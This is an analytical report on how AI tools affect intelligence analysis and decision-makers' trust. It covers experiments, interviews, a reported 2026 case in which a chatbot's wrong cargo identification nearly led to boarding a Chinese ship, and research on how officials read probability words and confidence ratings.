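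The group with the AI tool scored significantly higher on the questions. Its advantage was clearest on questions that could be answered with a few words or a number, and there was no significant difference on most of the questions that needed a longer argument. The AI group's probability judgements were also closer to the experts'. For example, almost all the experts thought it "highly unlikely" that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Most of the AI group agreed, while the other group's average answer was "unlikely". The group without AI had probably read less of the evidence in the time available.

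The scores measured how close participants came to the experts' views, so if the experts shared a mistaken view, a participant who agreed with them would still score well. Nitzl and colleagues also note that their scoring could not show whether the AI group had done better than the experts on some questions.

The AI tool had no significant effect on confidence, whereas people in the experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave became more confident when they had a machine's answers. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that both groups felt unsure because they knew they had not had time to read everything. Participants' confidence averaged 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 3, and the experts' averaged 2.38. The participants may have been right to be less confident, since they had far less time to examine the sources, and a faster search does not improve the sources themselves.

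The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect on confidence. With groups of 14 and 15, researchers can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, which is very large for a psychological experiment.

Two of the questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the correct answer was none. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and there were none. The AI search answered both wrongly because it always found a passage that seemed to fit. This is a serious weakness for intelligence work, where a lack of evidence for a claim can be an important finding.

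The wrong answers did not necessarily mislead participants. The AI group had a higher average score than the other group on every question except one, so it must have done better on at least one of the two questions that the tool answered wrongly. Participants could open the articles that the tool cited, which may have helped them notice the mistake. The paper's overall scores cannot show how many people checked the articles.

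This is the closest of these experiments to all-source analysis, because participants had to reconcile conflicting accounts, cite evidence and judge likelihood. But the material was all text from public news sites, and the participants were 27 on average and had less experience than the experts. The researchers also gave the AI group three functions at once and did not vary how sure the tool sounded. A follow-up could give every analyst the same machine-written answers, some of them wrong, but word them cautiously for half of them. Researchers could then compare how often each half repeated the errors and rejected the correct answers.

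### Which systems senior officers say they trust

Officers who receive AI-assisted assessments may have different concerns from the people who prepare them. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include future generals and admirals. Each officer rated nine imaginary systems used by the army in a war against a major power. The survey randomly varied nine features of the systems, including their purpose, precision, independence from human control and effect on casualties, to estimate how much each feature changed the officers' trust.

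On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), officers' trust averaged 0.70 for systems with the highest precision, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the lowest. Officers also preferred systems that left people some control, contributed more to the mission's success and operated under international regulation. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence, at 0.68, than for carrying out strikes.

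These ratings fit the West Point result in one respect, since both cadets and officers responded to information about how well a system performs. All the averages for precision were above the midpoint of the scale, although *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) had described US service members as questioning the merits of working in teams with machines. Both can be true, because an officer may trust a particular well-described system and still have doubts about working with machines in general.

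The survey did not ask officers to use any advice, and stated trust can be a poor guide to behaviour, as Sah and colleagues found with confident advisers. The officers also read a description of each system's precision and had no reason to doubt it. An official reading a real assessment may have no such description, or may see only the confidence the text expresses.

### When intelligence professionals gained or lost trust

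Interviews can cover real work that experiments leave out. Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, asked American intelligence professionals to describe an event that had made them gain or lose trust in an AI system. The two most prominent factors in their accounts were how well the system performed and whether people could understand its results.

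An earlier article, Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI*, details nine such events from naval intelligence, four in which people gained trust and five in which they lost it. Understanding the system, or failing to, was a factor in eight of the nine. Errors and false alarms contributed to three of the five losses of trust. Some people continued to trust a system despite its mistakes because they knew why it made them. One signals intelligence collector used a system to draw attention to possible targets but did not rely on it to identify them.

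In one case, a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier off Virginia reported a dangerous aircraft that could not have been there. The software gave each contact the most dangerous label it could not rule out, but the sailor did not know this and treated the label as an identification. The officer in charge almost sent the crew to battle stations before realising the mistake. In intelligence terms, the sailor had mistaken a worst case for a likely one. An unexplained label was enough to cause this error, without a high percentage or assertive wording.

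The officer then lost trust in the sailor, the sailor's supervisor and their whole section. Winning it back took them nearly half the deployment, and the sailor became afraid to make firm judgements. If an analyst passes on a machine's mistake, readers may likewise doubt the analyst's own work. That risk gives analysts a reason to check machine advice, but also to hedge or to avoid the machine altogether.

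Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 30 events and found 27 examples of other people affecting trust in AI. In ten of the examples, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the system. In four, it depended on whether people not using the AI confirmed its findings, as when another intelligence unit confirmed that a threat was in the area. Such confirmation is good evidence only if the other unit worked from different sources.

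Some participants had lost trust in a system because of the people who labelled its training data. According to one, these analysts had to make a definite choice each time because they could not record how confident they were or answer "I don't know". A system trained on such labels does not learn which were guesses, so users cannot recover that doubt from its output, and a well-informed user might distrust even a confident answer.

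Other accounts described how AI affected colleagues. In two cases, participants lost trust because their colleagues no longer had the expertise to recognise the system's errors. Another account described a team that took a month or more to produce a careful estimate, given as a range. By then, people had accepted the AI's figure and found the range less satisfying. The team had to ask them to tell their superiors that the earlier figure was wrong. A precise early answer can therefore be accepted before anyone has checked it, even if the analysts do not believe it.

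These accounts come from people who do the work, but they cannot show how common each problem is. People remember dramatic events better than routine ones. Losing trust in a poor system is also a reasonable judgement rather than a sign of algorithm aversion. Many of the naval examples involved tools for detecting or classifying objects, not systems that write assessments. A language model's fluent explanations could help users understand its answers, or could make users wrongly believe that they understand them.

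Lost trust may also be hard to repair. MITRE's *ELATE* (2024), a checklist for AI developers, cites a user from the interviews who had lost trust after an incident. The user spent hours a day going through reports, struggled to find relevant information and used the system less as a result. People who stop using a system no longer see when it is right, so they may keep avoiding it after developers have fixed the fault.

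## How a machine's claim becomes a finished intelligence report

An official who reads a finished report seldom sees the chatbot's answer that an analyst started with. Several people may have shortened, reworded and approved the claim by then, and each can remove information the reader needs to judge it. In spring 2026, a chatbot's false claim reached a US boarding party before officials looked closely at where it came from.

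### Uncertainty absorption

James March and Herbert Simon named this problem "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958), a founding work of organisation theory. It occurs when people draw conclusions from evidence and pass on the conclusions instead of the evidence. A clerk who reads forty field reports and tells a manager only that sales will fall has absorbed whatever doubts the reports contained.

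March and Simon did not treat this as a malfunction. No president can read every intercepted message, so somebody has to condense them. But whoever does this gains influence, because others act on their reading as if it were fact. Recipients can check whether a message is consistent with itself and with other messages, but otherwise they mostly have to trust the people who edited it. A language model's draft will usually be internally consistent, whether or not it is true.

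Doubt can disappear from a report even when everyone is honest about their own step. Suppose a chatbot gives an 80% chance that an intercepted message means a port's main crane has broken. An analyst thinks a broken crane would have a 70% chance of closing the port, and a supply officer thinks a closure would have a 90% chance of delaying a convoy. The chance that the crane has broken and will close the port and delay the convoy is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%, which is a "roughly even chance" on the US scale. If each person takes the previous conclusion as settled, the supply officer will report 90%, or "very likely".

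### From query to operational plan

The table follows a hypothetical claim about the port through six stages. No one lies at any stage, and most of the changes look like good editing.

| Stage | The claim at this stage | What later readers cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Asked "Has the strike closed the port?", a chatbot answers that it probably has, but that one of its two reports may repeat the other | The question took a strike for granted |
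| Draft | "Two reports indicate that a strike has probably closed the port." | The reports may not be independent |
| Review | "A strike has probably closed the port." | The claim depends on two reports and no imagery |
| Standard format | "Key judgement: a strike has probably closed the port. Confidence: moderate." | Whether anyone assessed the evidence before filling in the rating |
| Circulation | A briefing slide: "Port closed by strike" | Likelihood and confidence |
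| Operational planning | "Supplies will go by road." | The route depends on a doubtful claim |

More information can be lost at the first stage than the table shows. An analyst may ask a chatbot the same question three times and keep only the clearest answer. Any disagreement among the answers would be a sign of doubt, but later readers won't see it. If the model also writes the draft, it may combine what a source reported and what the model inferred in one sentence, with a reference that supports only the reported part.

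Review is the stage most likely to restore lost information, because a reviewer can open the sources. But a reviewer who sees only the text and its references can confirm that a reference exists, not that it supports the sentence. After review, the title and key judgement reach more people than the full report does. Some recipients can't check the claim because they lack the clearance to read the underlying intercepts. A correction may also fail to reach people who have copied the claim into a slide. Planners work on how to respond to the claim, and may assume that someone else has settled whether it is true.

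### The Chinese ship report

The case that Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN on 18 September 2026 went through most of these stages. Their account relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

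In a passage of CNN's story reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four sources said that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked further into the report, learned that the analyst had used AI, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship sailed on.

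CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The remark about war is one person's estimate of what a boarding would have led to. A diplomatic crisis without fighting was also possible.

The command and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official later told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026). No official account of the episode appears to have come out by early December 2026.

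### What the case shows about why readers believed it

Schuler writes that the familiar format "apparently" made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the report was formatted like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. Both are reasonable readings of CNN's account. But neither article quotes a commander explaining why the report was convincing, so the format's influence is an inference.

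The published accounts leave out several facts that would help to test this inference: whether the report gave a likelihood or a confidence level, whether the chatbot had expressed doubt that the analyst left out, and whether a second person reviewed the text before it circulated. Ornedo notes that it was also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The case therefore shows that a false machine-generated claim can pass through an intelligence system and set forces in motion, but not that confident wording was the reason.

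The preparations also don't prove that commanders believed the report. A commander who gave it only a 20% chance of being true might still ready a boarding team while somebody checked, because commanders can easily cancel a flight, but a ship carrying nuclear components could soon be out of reach. That would make the response more reasonable than the headlines suggest, although sending aircraft and armed boarders near a Chinese ship is risky too.

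The Maritime Executive calls the mistake a hallucination, the usual word for a model's invention of facts. CNN says the chatbot inaccurately identified the material, which could mean either that it invented a fact or that it drew a wrong inference from a real entry in the manifest. The difference matters for prevention because a reviewer can expose an invented source by looking for it, but to expose a wrong inference, the reviewer has to find the source, read it, and know enough about industrial goods to see that it does not support the conclusion.

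### The senators' request

Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The senators asked for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government departments, to have unrestricted access to examine the episode. They also asked for a review of a US strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data, and of whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed.

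IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes the senators' letter at length and notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. The senators wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination". Their letter is evidence of political concern, but its account of the ship comes from the same public report as all the other accounts.

The senators want tradecraft standards to ensure that no intelligence report in circulation contains an AI-generated error. No standard can ensure that, just as existing standards don't keep out all human error. An inspector general could more usefully find out which checks the report passed, who made them and what those people could see. This would show whether the analyst broke a rule or no rule applied. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different tools and that there is no single standard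 for verifying their output.

The Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which covers findings by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The ship episode should not be blamed on those vacancies without evidence that a full staff would have changed how one command checked its reports.

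### What takes the place of verification

Readers who cannot check a claim have to judge it by other signs, such as its format. A standard report has a serial number, classification markings, headings and a key judgement. For decades an analyst needed training and time to produce one, which made the layout weak evidence that somebody competent had worked on the contents. A language model can apply the same layout to any text in seconds, so layout, like length, is now a poor guide. Readers who formed their habits before 2023 may still rely on layout as much as they did then.

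Time pressure removes the chance to look further. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* argues that analytic standards matter at every level of command because they correct the biases of quick intuition. It rejects a common view in the US Army that the standards suit senior headquarters, where decisions are slower, but not the pace of operations lower down. Deadlines still limit which checks are possible, but a check is worth making if it can finish while there is still time to act, as it evidently could in the ship case. The same check would probably have taken no longer before the report circulated, and no aircraft would have taken off.

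Coordination between offices can give false comfort, because each office may assume that another has done the checking. Suppose three offices review a report, and each would find 60% of its errors by working carefully. If they work carefully and independently, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of the errors remain. If each relaxes because the others will also look, and finds only 20%, 51% remain. A single careful office would miss 40%. Real offices may not relax that much, but in Skitka's simulated cockpit, adding a second crew member did not reduce errors.

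Geography may have made this worse in the ship case. The analyst's command covers the Pacific, but the ship was in the Middle East, where a different command directs US forces. If that command prepared the boarding, its officers were probably acting on a report by someone they had never met and could not easily question.

Offices can also fail to share a doubt that somebody has written down. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites press reports about the investigation into the Minab strike. According to these reports, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that had no connection to the database the military uses to develop strike targets. If the reports are right, an analyst had checked the site seven years before the strike, and the people choosing targets never received the result.

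Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI for analysing imagery, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But verification requires enough people who know how to do it. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Shanahan also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades and that he could barely find people for the work in 2017.

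### One claim, many citations

Readers can mistake repetition of a claim for confirmation. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and a report of it is four times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. One report should raise the reader's belief to 31%, and three independent reports should raise it to 88%. If the second and third only repeat the first, the reader's belief should stay at 31%, but the reader needs to know that all three have the same origin. A model that searches thousands of documents may find a claim in a dozen of them and describe it as widely reported, even if all twelve have the same origin.

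News coverage of the ship shows how easily this happens. Many outlets carried the story, including all those named here, but every version goes back to CNN and its four sources. Some details also changed in the retelling. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the error, but in CNN's account the analyst wrote the faulty report and officials discovered the error. The Post also attributes the news about aircraft to "the two other sources", although one of CNN's sources for the aircraft was also a source for the boarding preparations, so three people appear as four. These errors are small, but a reader who saw only the Post's version could not notice them.

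The same thing happened on a much larger scale before the invasion of Iraq. In 2005, a presidential commission found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had issued almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons plants based on the claims of one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, and he had made the story up. Because the reports all relied on him, they did not corroborate one another.

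### Software that rewards speed and legibility

Reports also compete for attention, and the software that carries them affects which ones get it. In September 2026, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published *Judgment Under tempo*, an essay by Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence. Edmondson argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and calls these pressures structural rather than intentional. They act through selection, so they can have this effect even if no individual analyst becomes careless.

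In an invented example, two equally able analysts cover the same region. One issues three short reports a week, each with a plain headline. The other issues one, with two explanations and a paragraph on what would decide between them. Readers find the short reports easier to search, quote and put on a slide. After a year, most of what the agency has circulated about the region sounds confident, although neither analyst has become more confident. Language models add to the supply of short, clear reports, and a model that searches the archive for background will find mostly those.

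Edmondson's essay argues from professional experience and does not measure the effect. Measuring it would be hard, because Edmondson thinks these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors that an agency could count. The ship report is an imperfect illustration because its error was immediate. Edmondson proposes that analysts make their choice of "posture" explicit. An agency might do this by labelling each report as either a quick first reading or a considered judgement, which would show readers a difference that a uniform layout hides.

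### The check that stopped the operation

The most obvious reply is that the system worked. People examined the report before anyone boarded the ship, and they found the mistake. They could do so because it was still possible to establish that the analyst had used a chatbot and to compare its answer with the underlying intelligence. The officials also sensibly concentrated their effort where an error would do the most harm.

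But the check came late and seems to have depended on the scale of what was about to happen. Most reports lead to something smaller than an armed boarding, such as a change to a threat rating, a budget line or a paragraph in the next report, and none of these would make officials reopen the file. A false claim could affect many such decisions without being checked as this one was.

One success is also weak evidence of how often checks succeed. Journalists are more likely to hear about a dramatic near miss than about an error that a reviewer removed from a draft, and they can't report errors that nobody has found. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable mistakes had happened before. To estimate the success rate, an agency would have to trace each important claim in a random sample of its finished reports back to its source.

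### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

Intelligence reports were losing caveats long before chatbots existed. In October 2002, US agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative type of US assessment, on Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies admitted to having "little specific information" about Iraq's stockpile of chemical weapons, but judged that Saddam Hussein had probably stocked at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents, and possibly as much as 500. A public version, released within days, kept the word "probably" and gave a figure of a few hundred tonnes. It left out the admission, so readers could see how likely the agencies thought the stockpile was, but not how little evidence they had for it.

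The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry found that the editors of the public version had also removed phrases such as "we judge", which turned opinions into statements of fact. They had removed the names of the agencies that disagreed with particular conclusions, too. The Air Force's intelligence service doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons, and the public version left out that disagreement altogether. The names were useful because a reader might reasonably give extra weight to the Air Force's opinion about aircraft.

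The committee also found uncertainty absorption, which it called "layering", inside the classified estimate. In a few significant cases, analysts had built on earlier judgements without carrying forward the doubts about them. They had only about three weeks to write the document. The committee concluded that most of its main judgements were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reporting. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. Restoring every caveat to the public version would not have corrected the estimate, though it would have made readers less sure of it.

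Deadlines, editing and dependence on a single source were enough to mislead a government in 2002, which weakens any claim that AI created the problem. But in 2002 the doubts were in writing, with agencies' names beside them, and investigators could later compare the two versions line by line. If a chatbot states a wrong conclusion without reservation and an analyst accepts it, perhaps through automation bias, the record may never contain any doubt, and editors would have no caveat to restore.

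### What machine drafting changes

Machine drafting lets one person go from a question to a finished-looking report without involving anyone else. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". In the past, the analyst might have asked a shipping specialist to read the manifest, a colleague to comment on the draft and an editor to put it in the standard format. Any of them could have asked an awkward question, even without being a formal reviewer.

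Using AI twice does not replace those colleagues. When the analyst asked for a standard report, the AI's task was to present a conclusion, not to test it. Even asking it to check the draft might have achieved little, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the models they tested were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own.

The number of people who could write reports has also grown. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at every classification level. If there are more reports but no more experienced reviewers, each report gets less attention. For example, reviewers with 100 hours a week in total would have two hours for each of 50 reports, but only 30 minutes for each of 200, which may be enough time to correct the wording but not to open the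 sources.

A machine's reasoning is also harder to question afterwards. An analyst who wrote a report without a machine's help can usually recall why one source seemed better than another. A chatbot asked a week later why it preferred one source will give a fluent explanation, but that explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

Machine drafting could, however, leave a fuller record of how a claim was produced than human drafting does. Software can store the exact question, every answer, the model version and each document it retrieved, whereas an analyst's thoughts can't be replayed. From that record, a reviewer could see that a question was worded as if a strike were certain, or that a claim about nuclear components came from one ambiguous line in a manifest. The record would help only if it were attached to the report and recipients had the clearance and time to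 read it.

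## How decision-makers read stated probabilities and confidence levels

Officials can misread a finished report even with its caveats intact. Readers attach different odds to the same probability word, and they may mistake a confidence level, which rates the evidence, for a probability. Experiments suggest that putting figures in the same sentence as the word reduces the disagreement over odds, and that officials use confidence information sensibly when a report spells it out. Neither remedy helps if a machine supplied the wording and nobody made the judgement behind it.

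### What "serious possibility" meant to its readers

The 1951 US estimate on Yugoslavia called an attack that year a "serious possibility". Its most important readers were probably the State Department's policy planners, whose chairman asked a few days after it appeared what odds the phrase stood for, as Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*. Kent's answer of 65% startled the chairman, because the planners had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then questioned the board members who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a difference they hadn't noticed when they agreed on the phrase.

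Kent drew up a scale of five terms and spent years trying to get colleagues to use it. Some, whom he called "poets", thought that writing about human affairs could convey only a general impression. They also argued that many readers would miss an exact meaning however carefully analysts expressed it, and Kent reluctantly agreed. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. Official meanings have also changed. Kent listed "highly likely" as a synonym for "almost certain", or about 93%, but in Britain it now means about 80–90%.

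### How far a printed scale helps

NATO's scale defines "unlikely" as 10–40% and "likely" as 60–90%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, describe an experiment that tested whether readers interpret such terms as defined. The 1,202 online participants saw the scale and then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Each participant saw either the word "likely" or "unlikely" alone, the word with its range in brackets, or only the range. They then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

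Among people who saw only a word, the median estimate was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Those who saw a range distinguished the two forecasts much better, and adding the word to the range made no significant difference. About 11% of the word-only group answered 50% with no margin, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. They may not have thought of the word as a number at all. Leaving out everyone who answered about 50% brought the medians for both words into the official ranges, but the word-only group still gave less extreme estimates than people who saw ranges.

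Participants could reopen the scale before answering, and about half did. Reopening it helped people who were given only a word, but their interpretations still matched the official meanings less closely than those of people who were shown figures. Some of the word-only group saw a version of the scale without percentages, and their best estimates were not significantly worse than those of the rest of the group. A scale printed at the front of a report may therefore do little to help readers interpret a word like "likely" when they see it later in the report.

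These participants were members of the public, and officials who see the terms every week might do better. But putting figures in the sentence also helped in studies that didn't use NATO's scale. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, found this advantage with the US intelligence scale, and other researchers found it in 24 countries with sentences from climate reports.

Agencies could also base their probability scales on the meanings that people already give to the terms. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built such scales in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and analysts understood the resulting terms better than the official ones.

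### Whether figures make officials readier to act

Many agencies share PHIA's worry about false precision, and Mark Lowenthal warns in his widely used intelligence textbook that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". If false precision misleads officials, giving them a percentage instead of a word such as "likely" should make them more willing to act, or less inclined to wait for more information.

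In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested both predictions on 407 national security officials and a larger online sample. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. One version said the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and another gave the chance as 65%. Participants rated their support for the operation from 1 to 7.

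| Participants | Operations | Change in support when figures replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | Hostage rescue, drone strike, aid to local forces | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 199 officials at Air University | Hostage rescue | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people online | All three | −0.45 |

Numerical probabilities did not make any of these groups more willing to act. They increased people's willingness to wait for more information, which rose from 3.14 to 4.11 among the Air University officials. The evidence that numerical probabilities make officials more cautious about acting is weaker, because the War College group showed no significant overall change.

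The lower support may have come from a mismatch between the words and the figures. The researchers replaced each word with a figure near the middle of its band on a seven-step scale, which makes "unlikely" 35%. They cite a review of usage that puts the word's typical meaning at 16%. A raid with a 35% chance of harming civilians is a worse plan than one with a 16% chance, so people who saw figures may have understood the intended risks better.

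Both versions also told participants that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. The experiment therefore tested figures with a warning, and a percentage without one might have a different effect. When Kent's office had to supply speculative tables about nuclear stockpiles, it printed a caution across them in red in case somebody separated them from the text. A percentage that an analyst copies from a chatbot into a slide has no such warning attached.

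### Figures or words

Giving probabilities as numbers can make people overconfident. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the War College officials 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages gave probabilities an average of 26 points away from 50%, while those who chose from seven terms averaged 19 points. The extra certainty was unjustified and made their Brier scores 14% worse. The gap in accuracy was smaller under some other scoring methods and was not statistically significant among the more accurate half of the officials.

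Training may reduce this overconfidence. *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (Olson, 2025) reports that after Friedman gave officials feedback on their accuracy, the military colleges built the training into their core curricula.

Using words instead of percentages also has a drawback, because it discards information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match common probability terms, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Together, the two results suggest that percentages help when the forecaster is skilled but can do harm otherwise.

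Probability words can also imply what the reader should do. Kent noticed that calling a 30% chance of something important "unlikely" makes it sound safe to ignore, even though it deserves attention. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while figures do the opposite. This is a serious objection to using words in intelligence, where analysts are supposed to inform policy without steering it.

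Analysts still have a reason to state probabilities in words rather than numbers. Collins and Mandel found that when an event judged improbable happened anyway, forecasters seemed more credible if they had given a number, but when it did not happen, they seemed more credible if they had used words. Since most improbable events do not happen, an analyst who writes "unlikely" will usually seem more credible than one who gives a number.

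Stating a probability as a range, such as "60–75%", addresses much of the concern about false precision, because the reader learns both the odds and how rough they are. Mandel and Irwin suggest that agencies could drop verbal terms such as "likely" and let analysts state their own ranges. These would be more informative than the standard bands, which only define the terms. A reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" may think the analyst could not narrow the odds further. But a range can also look better founded than it is, particularly if a model generated it and nobody has checked the model's earlier ranges against outcomes.

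### Reading likelihood and analytic confidence together

In the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, analysts judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that this could have meant that the probability was 90%, or that it was 60% and most analysts accepted that figure. Officials hardly discussed the difference at the time. A paper from the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence staff, attributes the confusion over confidence levels to inconsistent use and to guidance that often came only after problems arose.

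Readers may treat high confidence as high probability. They may also read moderate confidence as lowering the stated probability, a mistake that ODNI's rule against putting the two in the same sentence is meant to prevent. Kent described a similar problem with the phrase "we believe it likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each stood for 75%, a literal reader could multiply them and get 56%, although the writer meant 75% and added "we believe" out of modesty.

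Friedman and Zeckhauser divide analytic confidence into three parts: how much reliable evidence there is, how much reasonable analysts disagree, and how much the estimate might change with further work. To test whether officials use this information, they gave 223 people at the National War College three scenarios, including a hostage rescue. Each scenario stated a probability (60% or 75% for the rescue) and briefly described each part of confidence. The researchers randomly varied the probability and all three descriptions.

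All four factors influenced the officials' answers. Disagreement among analysts and the prospect of new information affected support for acting, but the effect of reliable evidence on that support fell just short of statistical significance. The table shows how willing officials were to wait for more information, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Further work could change the estimate | Further work would change little |
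|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagreed significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagreed little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials became clearly less willing to wait only when analysts agreed and further work would change little. That is a sensible rule. If there is a 60% chance that hostages are in a building, and another day of surveillance is equally likely to raise that figure to 95% or lower it to 25%, waiting could prevent a pointless raid. If surveillance would leave the figure near 60%, waiting would only give the captors time to move.

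Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, later recalled that President George W. Bush faced a real decision of this kind in 2007. Hayden had no doubt that a Syrian reactor was part of a weapons programme, but he reported the judgement with low confidence because the agency could not find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike because his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat. The high likelihood might have supported a strike if the agency's confidence had not been low.

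The War College experiment shows that officials can use an explanation of the evidence, but it did not test whether they understand the labels that appear in real reports, such as "moderate confidence". A single label also combines three parts of confidence that often differ. When Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 people online to make political forecasts and rate each part, the three ratings were identical only 17% of the time.

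### When a machine supplies the rating

A language model can write "we assess with high confidence" because the phrase is common in its training data or in the template it is filling. To justify the phrase, somebody would have to judge whether the sources are reliable, ask whether other analysts disagree, and know what further collection is possible. That can depend on facts that are not in the files, such as whether a satellite will pass over the port tomorrow.

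Readers can misinterpret a numerical score in the same way. In an invented example, an analyst asks an AI search tool whether a port will reopen by June. The tool answers "yes", cites a statement by the port authority and displays an answer score of 85%. The score is well calibrated, but the developer's tests counted an answer as right if it matched the documents. The score is therefore the chance that the tool has read the documents correctly, not the chance that the port will reopen by June.

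| Step | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst rewrites the score in words | "It is highly likely that the port will reopen by June." | Treating the chance of a correct reading as the likelihood of the event |
| An official reads the sentence | The official believes the agency has high confidence in its evidence | Treating likelihood as analytic confidence |
| The official decides | The official cancels a road convoy without waiting for new images | Assuming that new evidence would change little |

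Suppose that 60% of the port authority's past announcements proved true, and that the port has a 50% chance of reopening if the tool has misread the statement. The chance of reopening is then (0.85 × 0.6) + (0.15 × 0.5), or about 59%. An official who understands "highly likely" as Kent did will put that chance at 93%.

An accurate report would read: "The port is likely to reopen by June. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it depends on one statement by the port authority, which has often been wrong about such dates." The report omits the 85% because that figure is the probability that the tool read the statement correctly. It belongs in the notes for a reviewer, who can open the statement and settle whether the tool read it correctly.

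If the score had instead been a calibrated probability that the port would reopen, "highly likely" would have been correct on the British scale. Reading it as high analytic confidence would still have been wrong, because a calibrated 85% can be based on limited evidence.

### What senior British officials wanted to know

Officials may also react to learning that a machine contributed to an assessment. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study of this from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. For the study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, individually or in groups. They also ran an exercise on election security in which 16 senior officials responded to invented results from an AI classification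 system.

The senior officials questioned the AI results much more closely than they usually question other intelligence. A minority wanted technical details, such as how developers had trained and tested the system and how it had performed in the past. All were uncomfortable with results nobody could explain and wanted other sources to confirm them. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

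This caution could be a form of under-reliance, but the exercise cannot show that, because the results were invented and so had no record of accuracy to compare with the officials' trust. The officials also knew that researchers were watching them, and the system sorted data rather than writing fluent prose. Their scrutiny also depended on being told that AI was involved, which officials in the Chinese ship case learned only shortly before the planned boarding.

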